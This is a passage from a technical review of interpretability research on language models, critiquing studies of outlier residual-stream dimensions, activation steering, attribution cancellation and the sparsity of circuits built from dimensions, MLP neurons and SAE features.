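They ranked the dimensions in two ways: by the accuracy lost on those 50 questions, and by the size of their activations on 50 other questions. The second ranking averages a dimension's value over the tokens of each question, takes the absolute value, and averages again over questions and layers:

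$$s_i = \frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l,\,n}\big|\bar{h}_{i}(l,n)\big|$$

Here $\bar{h}_{i}(l,n)$ is the average value of dimension $i$ over the tokens of question $n$ at layer $l$, for $L$ layers and $N$ questions.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over subjects.

| Model (normal accuracy) | Ranked by | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (56.5%) | Accuracy lost | −14.6 | −9.7 | −5.8 | −4.1 | −2.3 |
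| | Activation size | −11.4 | −5.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B (73.3%) | Accuracy lost | −51.3 | −34.6 | −9.9 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| | Activation size | −37.6 | −49.9 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.7 |

The first ranking exaggerates the number of important dimensions. It selects the largest accuracy losses from thousands of results and reports them on the same questions used for selection. Each question is worth 2 points, so a loss of one or two questions could easily be chance. In Gemma, zeroing a single dimension also raised accuracy by at least 2 points for an average of 38 dimensions per subject. The second ranking avoids this bias because it selects dimensions on separate questions. Under this ranking, zeroing the two largest dimensions in Qwen drastically reduces accuracy, while zeroing the fifth barely lowers it.

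Qwen's collapse looks general, as one would expect from removing massive activations. Its accuracy falls to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it often fails to give a valid answer. In Gemma, the largest dimension is 334, which averages about 2,044 across layers on the start-of-text marker. It also exceeds 100 on many other tokens, so it behaves like an outlier dimension too. Setting it to zero can disrupt attention sinks and change the divisor in every RMSNorm, whatever the question's subject.

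Zeroing each dimension in turn controls for the number of dimensions changed, but not for the size of the change. On biology questions, dimension 334 has an average activation size of 115, compared with 1.17 for a typical dimension. Roh and colleagues did not test replacing a dimension's value with its mean or making a change of the same length in a random direction, and they ran no rotation control.

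### Dimensions for biology and mathematics

Roh and colleagues argue that these extreme dimensions also specialize by academic subject. They call a dimension active on a question if its value is more than three standard deviations from the mean, but they don't say whether they take the mean over dimensions or questions. They look for dimensions whose rate of activity differs by more than 30 percentage points between high school biology and mathematics questions. Dimensions 682 and 1261 are active more often on biology questions, and dimensions 987 and 1046 on mathematics questions.

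The researchers also list the tokens with the highest values in each important dimension. Dimension 2106 has high values on "ATP", "phosphorylation" and "glycerol", and biological terms make up 73% of its top 100 tokens in biology questions. Dimension 334 seems to respond to the topic, with high values on "biology" and "mathematics". The percentages are hard to interpret because a language model classified the tokens under instructions to prefer the subject category whenever a token was relevant to it, and because they don't report how common such tokens are in the questions overall.

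The values are also a reason for caution. In one biology question, dimension 334 has a value of 147 on "biology" and 121 on "the", so the topic changes it only modestly. In a geometry question, dimension 1046, which supposedly responds to numbers and symbols, is strongly negative on most of the text and closest to zero on the numbers. Its ten highest values there run from 0.4 down to −6.3. It may still distinguish numbers from words, but describing it as "activating" on numbers is misleading.

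Most of the important dimensions are also shared between subjects. Eight of the ten largest in the biology questions are also among the ten largest in mathematics, and the top four are in the same order. One shared dimension, 1645, has high values on words such as "Answer" and "questions" that are part of the exam format.

To test for specificity, the researchers zeroed a dimension from the subject's own ranking, then one of equal rank from a random other subject.

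| Rank | Change with the subject's own dimension | Change with another subject's dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5.23 | −1.86 |
| 5 | −3.37 | −1.89 |
| 10 | −3.37 | −1.75 |
| 15 | −1.16 | −0.74 |
| 20 | −1.09 | −0.21 |

The subject's own dimension causes the larger loss at every rank. If the damage were purely general, the two columns should be about equal, so this is the study's best evidence for a specific effect. But the difference is at most 3.4 points, far less than the losses from the largest dimensions. A more direct test would zero dimension 2106 and check whether biology scores fall while mathematics scores stay the same, but the paper does not include one.

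### Steering toward correct answers

Roh and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy by shifting these dimensions. For each subject, they averaged Gemma 2 2B's vectors on questions it had answered correctly and subtracted the average for questions it had got wrong. Adding this difference $v$ to the residual stream is a common form of steering. Their version adds only the entries in the $k$ dimensions with the largest activations:

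$$h' = h + \alpha\,(m \odot v)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for those dimensions and 0 for the rest. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.09 points, compared with 1.51 points for steering all 2,304 dimensions.

For each subject, they reported the best result over all settings on the same 50 questions used for evaluation. They tried ten settings for steering the whole vector, one for each strength $\alpha$, and 50 for their own method, which combined the ten strengths with five values of $k$. Trying more settings tends to produce a higher maximum by chance. Suppose steering had no real benefit and each setting changed the score randomly, with a standard deviation of one question, or 2 percentage points. The best of ten independent settings would gain about 3.1 points on average, and the best of 50 about 4.5. The real settings are not independent, so the bias should be smaller, but it could still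 account for much of the improvement.

Fixing $k$ for all subjects makes the comparison fairer.

| Dimensions steered | Share of the width | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3% | 1.47 |
| 200 | 8.7% | 1.61 |
| 300 | 13.0% | 1.86 |
| 400 | 17.4% | 1.86 |
| 500 | 21.7% | 2.07 |
| All 2,304 | 100% | 1.51 |

Steering 100 dimensions works about as well as steering the whole vector. Steering 500 produces roughly 16 more correct answers out of 2,850 than steering the whole vector. Four other models showed a similar advantage of 1 to 2 points when the researchers again reported results from the best settings for each subject.

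The MMLU experiment did not compare these dimensions with randomly chosen ones, so even a reliable gain would not show that they are special. The researchers made that comparison only for a different behaviour, and they matched the number of dimensions but not the size of the change. Large dimensions will often have large entries in $v$ too, so steering 500 of them may preserve most of the original intervention.

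## How totals over heads and layers can hide a few dimensions

Most studies of influence score whole heads, MLP blocks or layers, because a model has far fewer of these than individual dimensions. Each score is a total or an average over many numbers, so it can be close to zero even when one of them is large, because the others cancel it or averaging dilutes it. With cosine similarity, one dimension with very large values can instead determine the result and hide all the others.

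### Two ways to divide a head's total

Before its output matrix $W_O$ expands the result to the width of the residual stream, a head computes a short vector, often of 128 numbers. These numbers are "head dimensions", as distinct from the dimensions of the residual stream. Let $z_k$ be the value of head dimension $k$ and $w_i$ the weight of residual-stream dimension $i$ in the output. With the divisor of the final normalization held fixed, the head's direct contribution is

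$$C = \sum_{k}\sum_{i} z_k\,W_{O,ki}\,w_i$$

One can add up these products by head dimension or by residual-stream dimension. The table shows both for a head with two dimensions in a residual stream of width three.

| | Stream dimension 1 | Stream dimension 2 | Stream dimension 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head dimension 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Head dimension 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
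| Total | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Head dimension 1 contributes 1.0, but no residual-stream dimension contributes more than 0.4. A strong effect from one head dimension can therefore be spread over several dimensions of the stream. The same is true of an MLP neuron, because both add a multiple of a fixed vector to the stream.

### Cancellation and dilution

Suppose that one head dimension raises a logit difference by 1.0 and the other 127 each lower it by 0.008. The head's total is $1.0 - 127 \times 0.008 = -0.016$. Because of this cancellation, a researcher who ranks heads by their totals would discard it. The table compares this head (A) with head B, in which one head dimension contributes everything, and head C, in which all 128 contribute equally.

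| Head | Largest contribution | Each of the other 127 | Sum | Mean | Mean absolute value | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.016 | −0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.90 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 1 |
| C | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 1.0 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0 |

The last column is a standard index of how unevenly $n$ contributions $c_k$ share a total:

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_k |c_k| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_k c_k^2}}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

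It is 0 if all of them have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero.

The sum for head A correctly shows that the head as a whole has almost no direct effect on this output, but it doesn't show that patching one head dimension could change the output by 1.0. That dimension accounts for half of the absolute total. If the 128 contributions were products of random numbers, it would take about 19 of the largest to reach half.

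Heads B and C illustrate dilution. Both have a mean of 0.0078, which looks negligible and doesn't show that B's mean comes entirely from a single head dimension. Dilution is more harmful when the other head dimensions also vary for unrelated reasons. Suppose a concept raises one head dimension by 1.0, and all 128 have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. That dimension alone detects the concept with an AUC of 0.92. The sum of all 128 contains the same signal, but the standard deviation of its noise is about eleven times as large, so its AUC is only 0.55.

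Cancellation also occurs in trained networks. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured it in ResNet-50, an image classifier that applies each filter, or channel, at every position in an image. They used integrated gradients to score each channel's contribution to the predicted class at each position, then added up each channel's positive and negative scores separately. In early layers, channels with large positive totals also tended to have large negative ones, so their net scores understated their influence. This correlation weakened in later layers. The scores cancelled across image positions, not across dimensions, but adding up a dimension's scores over the tokens of a text could hide that dimension's influence in the same way.

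Leaving out the negative contributions avoids the cancellation, but percentages are then shares of the positive total rather than of the net effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla chooses the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The model has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, or 5,200 components in all. Of these, 45 account for 80% of the sum of the positive direct effects. If the positive effects added up to 10 and the negative ones to −6, those 45 components would contribute 8, twice the net effect of 4.

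### Dominance

Dominance is the case where one dimension is so large that it determines a measure meant to describe the whole vector. It first attracted attention in work on cosine similarity, which one can split by dimension:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated each dimension's contribution to the cosine similarity between tokens, using 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia and four early transformers with 768 dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension had a mean of 180.0, while the others had a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. If that dimension were exactly 180 for every token, two tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 even if their other values were unrelated.

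Timkey and van Schijndel then removed the dimensions with the largest terms and checked how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining dimensions explained.

| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share from the largest dimension | Variation explained without it | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
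| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% | 15.0% |

In GPT-2, the largest dimension accounts for three-quarters of the average similarity, but removing it hardly changes which pairs are more similar than others, because its large, nearly constant value raises every similarity by about the same amount. In BERT, removing one dimension changes almost the entire pattern of similarities, so cosine similarity mostly measures that dimension. The same is true of XLNet's last layer, where the remaining dimensions explain only 2.8% of the variation.

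The dimensions that dominate similarity do not dominate the output to the same extent. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each dimension in the last four layers and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. Removing the dominant dimensions had a negligible effect in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, though the mismatch between similarity and output was smaller in BERT. Roh and colleagues, by contrast, caused a collapse in Qwen3 8B by zeroing a single dimension. An important difference is that Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the dimension after normalization, when it had already contributed to the divisor, so the other dimensions kept their usual scale.

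As a remedy, they recommend standardizing each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought cosine similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity in almost every layer. The last layers seemed to represent word meaning poorly before standardization, but did about as well as the middle layers after it. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant dimensions there also have very high variance.

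Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation works only because the dominant direction lies along a standard axis. Applying a Hadamard rotation first would spread a single dominant dimension equally across all axes. The axes would then have roughly the same standard deviation, so dividing by it would leave the dominant direction in place.

### Steering part of a head

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that steering a whole unit mixes helpful parts with harmful ones. They tested this on the chat version of Llama 2 7B with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. They steered all 128 dimensions of the seventh head in layer 27 with two existing methods, ITI and SADI, and then steered single head dimensions.

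| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.52% |
| Whole head, ITI | 71.56% |
| Whole head, SADI | 73.70% |
| Head dimension 84 only | 74.53% |

Some other head dimensions lowered accuracy. Steering four helpful dimensions together (28, 40, 84 and 92) worked better than steering 84 alone, but adding two harmful ones, 108 and 116, reduced the benefit.

Dimension 84 is a head dimension, so steering it can change all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. Feng and colleagues found a similar mixture of helpful and harmful units in the output of the MLP in layer 20. This output is more relevant to the stream's own structure because it has one number for each residual-stream dimension, but each number is only the amount this MLP adds to that dimension. Feng and colleagues expect their method to work on the residual stream itself, but they tested it only on heads and MLPs.

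The result also doesn't show that one head dimension is better than every larger intervention. In the paper's main comparison, the best settings of ITI and SADI, which can steer several heads, reached 74.10% and 74.35% on the same questions. A third method, CAA, which adds a vector to the entire residual stream, reached 74.98%.

Dimension 84 may help by making "yes" more likely regardless of the question. On an example where "yes" was correct, steering this dimension promoted "yes" and suppressed "no". If the unsteered model answered "no" too often, a constant push toward "yes" would improve accuracy without improving the model's understanding of the questions. Measuring accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct would show whether this happened.

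### The best of many small units

Feng and colleagues tested every fourth head dimension, 32 in total. Even if none had a real benefit, the best of them would have improved accuracy by chance, and this chance improvement grows with the number of dimensions tested.

It also depends on the number of questions and how many answers the steering changes. BoolQ has 3,270 test questions. Suppose that steering a useless head dimension makes 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong, in either direction with equal probability. The change in accuracy then has a standard deviation of

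$$\sqrt{0.10/3270} \approx 0.55 \text{ percentage points}$$

The best of 32 independent results is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so chance alone would produce a gain of 1.1 points. The same calculation gives the following values for larger searches and for COPA, a reasoning test with only 500 questions.

| Units tried in Llama 2 7B | Number | Expected maximum in standard deviations | Chance gain, 3,270 questions | Chance gain, 500 questions |
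|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourth dimension of one head | 32 | 2.07 | 1.1 points | 2.9 points |
| All heads | 1,024 | 3.2 | 1.8 points | 4.6 points |
| MLP outputs in one layer | 4,096 | 3.6 | 2.0 points | 5.1 points |
| MLP outputs in all layers | 131,072 | 4.4 | 2.4 points | 6.3 points |

Head dimension 84 improved accuracy by 4.01 points, or about 131 questions, well above the chance gain of 1.1 points. Trying ten steering strengths for each of the 32 would raise the chance gain only to about 1.6 points. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement over the unsteered model, but it could easily produce the advantage over SADI on the same head, which is 0.83 points, or 27 questions.

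Feng and colleagues don't describe using a separate set of questions to choose dimension 84. They probably chose the dimension and reported its accuracy on the same questions, because the unsteered accuracy in this experiment, 70.52%, is the same as in their results for the full test set.

Their full method, AUSteer, provides better evidence because it does not choose units by test accuracy. It gives the model up to 1,000 pairs of texts, each pair containing the same question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. It selects the units whose values are most consistently higher or most consistently lower with the right answer, and steers at most 100 of them. The table shows the average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tasks.

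| Model | Unsteered | SADI | AUSteer on heads | AUSteer on MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.01% | 59.49% | 59.64% | 61.34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.21% | 82.05% | 82.83% | 83.96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.64% | 80.80% | 83.21% | 81.50% |

The number of units and the steering strength still came from a broad search. When the researchers chose both with only 100 validation examples, the average for Llama 2 fell from 61.34% to 61.03%, so the broad search made little difference. Steering randomly chosen MLP outputs in Gemma gave only 79.08%, which shows that the choice of units matters. However, this comparison doesn't test whether directions in a rotated basis would work as well as individual units.

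On COPA, steering fewer than 100 MLP outputs raised Llama 2's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.8%, but steering more of them reduced the gain. Accuracy was 77.2% with 200 outputs, 73.2% with 500 and 70.8% with 1,000. This supports the view that grouping a few useful units with many others can hide their effect.

AUSteer changes few values, but it changes each by a large factor. It multiplies each selected value by $1+\alpha r$, where $r$ is the fraction of pairs in which the value is higher with the right answer. If the value is usually lower with the right answer, the factor is $1-\alpha r$, where $r$ is the fraction of pairs in which it is lower. The best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 8 to 100. With $\alpha = 50$ and $r = 0.8$, the value becomes 41 times as large. Steering 100 units this strongly could move the vector further than changing all of them slightly.

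### Heads as arbitrary groups

If the parts of a head worked together on one task, a few heads should account for most of an output. Melander and colleagues tested this in ViT-B, an image-classification transformer with 12 heads in each layer. Their method, CODEC, scores how much each unit contributes to the output and then looks for groups of units that contribute together. They summed the contributions within each head and computed the Hoyer sparsity of the 12 totals. For comparison, they randomly assigned the same head dimensions to 12 groups.

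The real heads were only slightly sparser than the random groups, and the difference was well within the variation between images. Single head dimensions, which the paper calls "channels", were much sparser, with an index sometimes above 0.5. The important head dimensions seem to be scattered across heads, so a ranking of heads would miss most of this concentration.

Across 768 numbers, products of two independent Gaussian variables have an index of about 0.38, so a moderate value can arise without special structure, and 0.5 is less extreme than it may seem. Unlike the result for whole heads, the result for single head dimensions depends on the choice of axes within each head.

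CODEC also scores residual-stream dimensions, which Melander and colleagues call "token features". The contributions of these dimensions were sparser than their activations. Melander and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on contributions and on activations, used them to find groups of dimensions associated with an image class, and ablated the most prominent ones. Ablating groups based on contributions damaged the intended class more than other classes, especially in late layers. Ablating groups based on activations damaged other classes more than the intended one in the deeper half of the model, so the dimensions with large values for a class were not the ones that supported it.

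These experiments sum each dimension's contributions over all parts of the image. Melander and colleagues caution that this may not suit vision transformers, and opposite contributions from different parts could cancel. The head result also concerns the classification of images as a whole, so it does not rule out heads that specialize in narrower tasks, such as the heads in Chinchilla that copy the letter of the correct answer.

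### When the stream dilutes a head

A larger total can also hide a single head. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared how Mistral 7B represents demographic groups with how those groups answer surveys. He described each of 169 groups, such as people of a particular age and political party, in a prompt and calculated the cosine distance between the model's vectors for each pair of groups. He then checked how well these distances correlated with the differences between the groups' real answers.

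He did this for the residual stream after every layer and for all 1,024 heads. As a control, he projected the stream onto 1,024 random sets of 128 directions, matching the 128 dimensions of a head. He chose the best location of each type on some of the data and measured its correlation on the rest, so that having more candidates would not give a type an advantage.

| Attributes that define the groups | Best head | Best residual-stream layer | Best random projection |
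|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Religion and party | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Race and party | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Race and ideology | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Race and religion | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The best head matches the surveys clearly better in five of the six cases, and only slightly better for education and income. Measuring on held-out data matters because the best of 1,024 heads can reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 even in randomly shuffled data. Robbani found the same advantage for heads in a second model, Qwen3 8B.

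He attributes the difference to dilution, because the few heads that represent the groups well supply only a small part of the residual stream. The random projections show that the advantage does not come just from comparing shorter vectors.

A few very large residual-stream dimensions could produce the same pattern by dominating the cosine distances. A random projection would mix them into all 128 of its directions, so they would dominate the projected distances too. Subtracting the mean vector lowered the correlation within each of the three attribute pairs Robbani tested, so an outlier dimension with a constant value is probably not the cause. A dimension with a large variance still could be, and standardizing each dimension before measuring the distances would test for this.

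Adding a head's output to the stream does not necessarily destroy the information in it. Cosine distance gives more weight to directions with larger components, but a later head can read one direction and ignore the rest. A signal that is hard to find in the whole vector may therefore still be easy for the model to use.

### Parts that act only together

A whole head or layer is the right level of analysis when its parts have little effect except in combination, as with the four critical units in the small Llama models. All 128 dimensions of a head use the same attention weights, so they change together when the head attends to a different token. Replacing only one of them with its value from another run leaves the other 127 with values from the original token.

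Robbani's patching experiments suggest that all the heads in a layer can act together. One head in layer 11 matched the survey data for all six attribute pairs. Patching it alone, which he tried for three of the pairs, never moved the model's answers significantly toward those of the intended group. Patching all 32 heads in the layer did so for age and party, producing 41% of the change caused by replacing the group in the prompt, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The evidence was stronger for race and ideology ($p = 0.002$), for which he reports only the joint patch. The changes were small in absolute terms, since even replacing the entire group description moved the answers by less than 2% of their average error.

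Sometimes a few directions within a head are a better unit than the whole head or its individual dimensions. In the Chinchilla heads that copy the correct letter, Lieberum and colleagues found that the queries, keys and values could each be represented with three directions without loss of performance on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They found these directions with singular value decomposition, so each direction can mix all of the head dimensions. The same directions only partly explained the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random letters, which suggests that even a compact description may hold only for the prompts used to find it.

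## Whether dimensions, neurons, heads or learned features give the sparsest account

Even if a few dimensions account for a behaviour, a smaller number of heads, MLP neurons or SAE features might also account for it. In direct comparisons, explaining a behaviour takes far fewer MLP neurons or SAE features than dimensions. Dimensions do better when the test is whether one can change a single variable inside the model without disturbing others.

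### Faithfulness and completeness

To compare units, researchers rank them with an attribution score, keep the $k$ highest and ablate the rest. The units they keep form a circuit, $C$. Let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as a logit difference, and write $m(M)$ for its value in the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ for its value when every unit is ablated. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

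A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every unit ablated. Completeness is the faithfulness of all the other units when the circuit is ablated. Despite the name, a good circuit has a completeness near 0.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If ten units alone give 3.6, their faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating only those ten leaves a difference of 3.2, their completeness is 0.8. The ten units are enough to produce the behaviour, but they are far from a full account of it because the other units can produce almost as much of it without them.

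Researchers then plot both values against $k$. The sparsest units are those whose faithfulness reaches 1 and completeness reaches 0 at the smallest $k$. The curves also depend on how the units are ranked. In the earlier linear example, the two dimensions with the highest absolute scores cancel. If input A supplies the ablated values, keeping only those two gives a faithfulness of 0, although keeping only dimension 3 gives 1. A curve therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of units needed, and a better ranking can make the same units look much sparser.

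Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out units that oppose the behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore summarizes each faithfulness curve in two ways. The area under the curve rewards circuits that promote the behaviour. The area between the curve and 1 penalizes any difference from the full model, in either direction.

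### Counting units fairly

In a raw count, an entire MLP block and a single number each count as one unit. The table shows how much these units differ in size in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions.

| Unit | Number in the model | Values per unit and token |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 32 | 4,096 |
| Attention head | 1,024 | 128 |
| Dimension, counted once per layer | 131,072 | 1 |
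| MLP neuron | 458,752 | 1 |
| SAE feature, eight per dimension in each layer | 1,048,576 | 1 |

Three heads make a shorter list than 300 MLP neurons, but they hold 384 values per token. Mueller and colleagues correct for this by counting fractions of a block. They treat the model as a graph in which an edge $(u,v)$ connects a block $u$ to a later block $v$ that reads its output, and define a circuit's size as

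$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

where $N_u$ is the set of entries in the output of $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of entries in the circuit. Keeping 41 of the 4,096 entries in an MLP's output therefore counts as 1% of each of its outgoing edges.

This rule would favour large dictionaries if applied to an SAE. A set of 100 units would count as 0.3% of a layer's 32,768 SAE features but 2.4% of its 4,096 dimensions. One could instead count the bits needed to specify which $k$ of $N$ units are selected, $\log_2\binom{N}{k}$. Choosing 200 units takes about 2,150 bits for dimensions, 2,520 for MLP neurons and 2,750 for SAE features, so the size of the pool makes only a modest difference. Neither count includes the SAE itself, which has 4,096 learned weights for each feature's direction.

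A fair comparison would also use the same tokens, replacement values and ranking method for every type of unit. It would leave the same parts of the model running, and it would count whatever a set of units fails to capture.

### Heads and MLP blocks against MLP neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares large units (heads and MLP blocks) with small ones (MLP neurons) by selecting the top 10% of each for every input. The five models tested had 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. The paper defines the circuit for each of six tasks as the units selected on at least half of the inputs.

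With a version of integrated gradients, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the heads and blocks selected on a single input, but only 3.9% of the MLP neurons. The neurons were more specific to their task, however, as ablating a task's own neurons did much more damage than ablating another task's. For heads and blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. The same short list of heads and MLP blocks may therefore describe what the model needs for almost any task.

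Selecting the same percentage of each type of component still gives very different counts, since 10% of the MLP neurons is more than 22,000. Many of those neurons probably matter so little that their ranks are mostly noise, which could explain part of the low overlap between inputs. Overlap remained low when the researchers selected 1%, but that is still more than 2,000 neurons.

The selected units also depended heavily on the attribution method. For the same task, integrated gradients and relevance patching selected circuits of heads and blocks that shared only 23% of their combined units. The circuits that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks shared 56%. For MLP neurons, the two methods' circuits shared 16%.

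### SAE features against dimensions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report the best-known result in favour of SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, for example by predicting "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer, with 64 features per dimension. They then ranked the features by integrated gradients, kept the top-ranked ones and replaced the rest with their mean values.

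In circuits built from SAE features, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuit eliminated the model's performance, but the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any direction aligned with the basis, whether or not a nonlinearity precedes it. At the three sites they studied, each "neuron" is either a residual-stream dimension or the amount that one block adds to a dimension. Their result is therefore strong evidence that SAE features are sparser than dimensions, but they didn't test MLP neurons.

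The size of the advantage is uncertain because an SAE reconstructs a vector only approximately. The error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance, and the circuits could include it as a node. In Pythia-70M, an error node is a vector with 512 entries, so a single node holds as many numbers as all the dimensions at that site and token. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with single "neurons" unfair. Performance fell severely when they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, and less when they removed those for attention and MLP outputs.

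*RelP* (2025), which introduced relevance patching, repeats the comparison on Pythia-70M and finds a similar completeness result. It also cautions that error nodes are fundamentally different from single neurons.

A small feature circuit can also leave much of a behaviour unexplained. Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail a circuit for sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". They raised the score threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable, which left 86. These nodes show a plausible mechanism, in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry this information past the clause. But they reproduce only about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb (a faithfulness of 0.21).

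### MLP neurons against their outputs

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with actual MLP neurons. They compared four sites in Llama 3.1 8B on the same agreement tasks, using 300 sentence pairs to select circuits and 40 to evaluate them.

| Site | Meaning of one entry | SAE also tested |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | A dimension | Yes |
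| Attention output | The amount attention adds to a dimension | Yes |
| MLP output | The amount the MLP adds to a dimension | Yes |
| MLP activations | An MLP neuron | No |

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries. The comparison is unusually fair because an MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, so replacing all the activations with their means has the same effect as replacing all the output entries with theirs. The two curves therefore begin and end at the same behaviour, and differ only in how they divide the MLP's contribution.

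The output entries probably do so badly because each neuron writes to many dimensions. If a neuron's output weights are no more concentrated than a random direction, the largest 508 or so account for only half of the weight vector's squared length. Neurons can share dimensions, so 200 neurons would not require 200 times as many dimensions as one, but a circuit of output entries would still be much larger than a circuit of neurons.

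Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinearity, which gives MLP neurons a privileged basis that the output lacks. Outlier dimensions and the rotation tests of de Varda and colleagues show that the standard basis of the residual stream is somewhat privileged, but evidently not enough to concentrate this behaviour in a few output entries.

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Relevance patching removed this difference, and about 200 MLP neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. It also improved the circuits for MLP outputs and the residual stream, so the factor of 100 may not hold with this method.

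The results were similar for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In the smaller model, MLP neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than those from MLP outputs, and increasing the number of SAE features per layer from about 16,000 to 65,000 made no significant difference. MLP neurons also kept their advantage in Llama when the researchers ranked units without matched sentence pairs.

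The test ablates only units at the chosen site, so the 200 neurons do not fully explain how the model makes verbs agree. Every attention head still runs when the circuit is made of MLP neurons, but a circuit of residual-stream dimensions has to carry everything that later layers need. Comparing MLP neurons with the residual stream is therefore less fair than comparing them with MLP outputs. The same neuron at two tokens also counts as two units, and the SAE circuits could again include error nodes.

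A small set of neurons can still have many connections. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 edges between those neurons to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. They note that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

Individual MLP neurons can nonetheless have clear effects. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital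 to the state.

### Isolating one variable

A behaviour such as answering a multiple-choice question involves several variables, including the correct answer's position and letter. The second part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests how well different units isolate one of these variables.

Suppose two questions label their options with different letters, and the correct answer is the third option in the first question and the second option in the second question. A researcher copies the values of selected units from the model's run on the second question into its run on the first. If those units hold only the position of the correct answer, the model should now choose the letter of the second option in the first question. If they hold the answer letter, it should choose the correct letter from the second question. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the predicted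 output.

The benchmark compares five ways to choose the units. Three learn a mask that selects standard dimensions, principal components (perpendicular axes along which the vectors vary most) or SAE features. The fourth, distributed alignment search, learns a new set of perpendicular directions for each variable. The fifth copies the full vector. The table shows average scores over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with the best layer in parentheses.

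| Variable | Learned directions | Standard dimensions | Principal components | SAE features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, science questions | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Answer position, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Answer letter, colour questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
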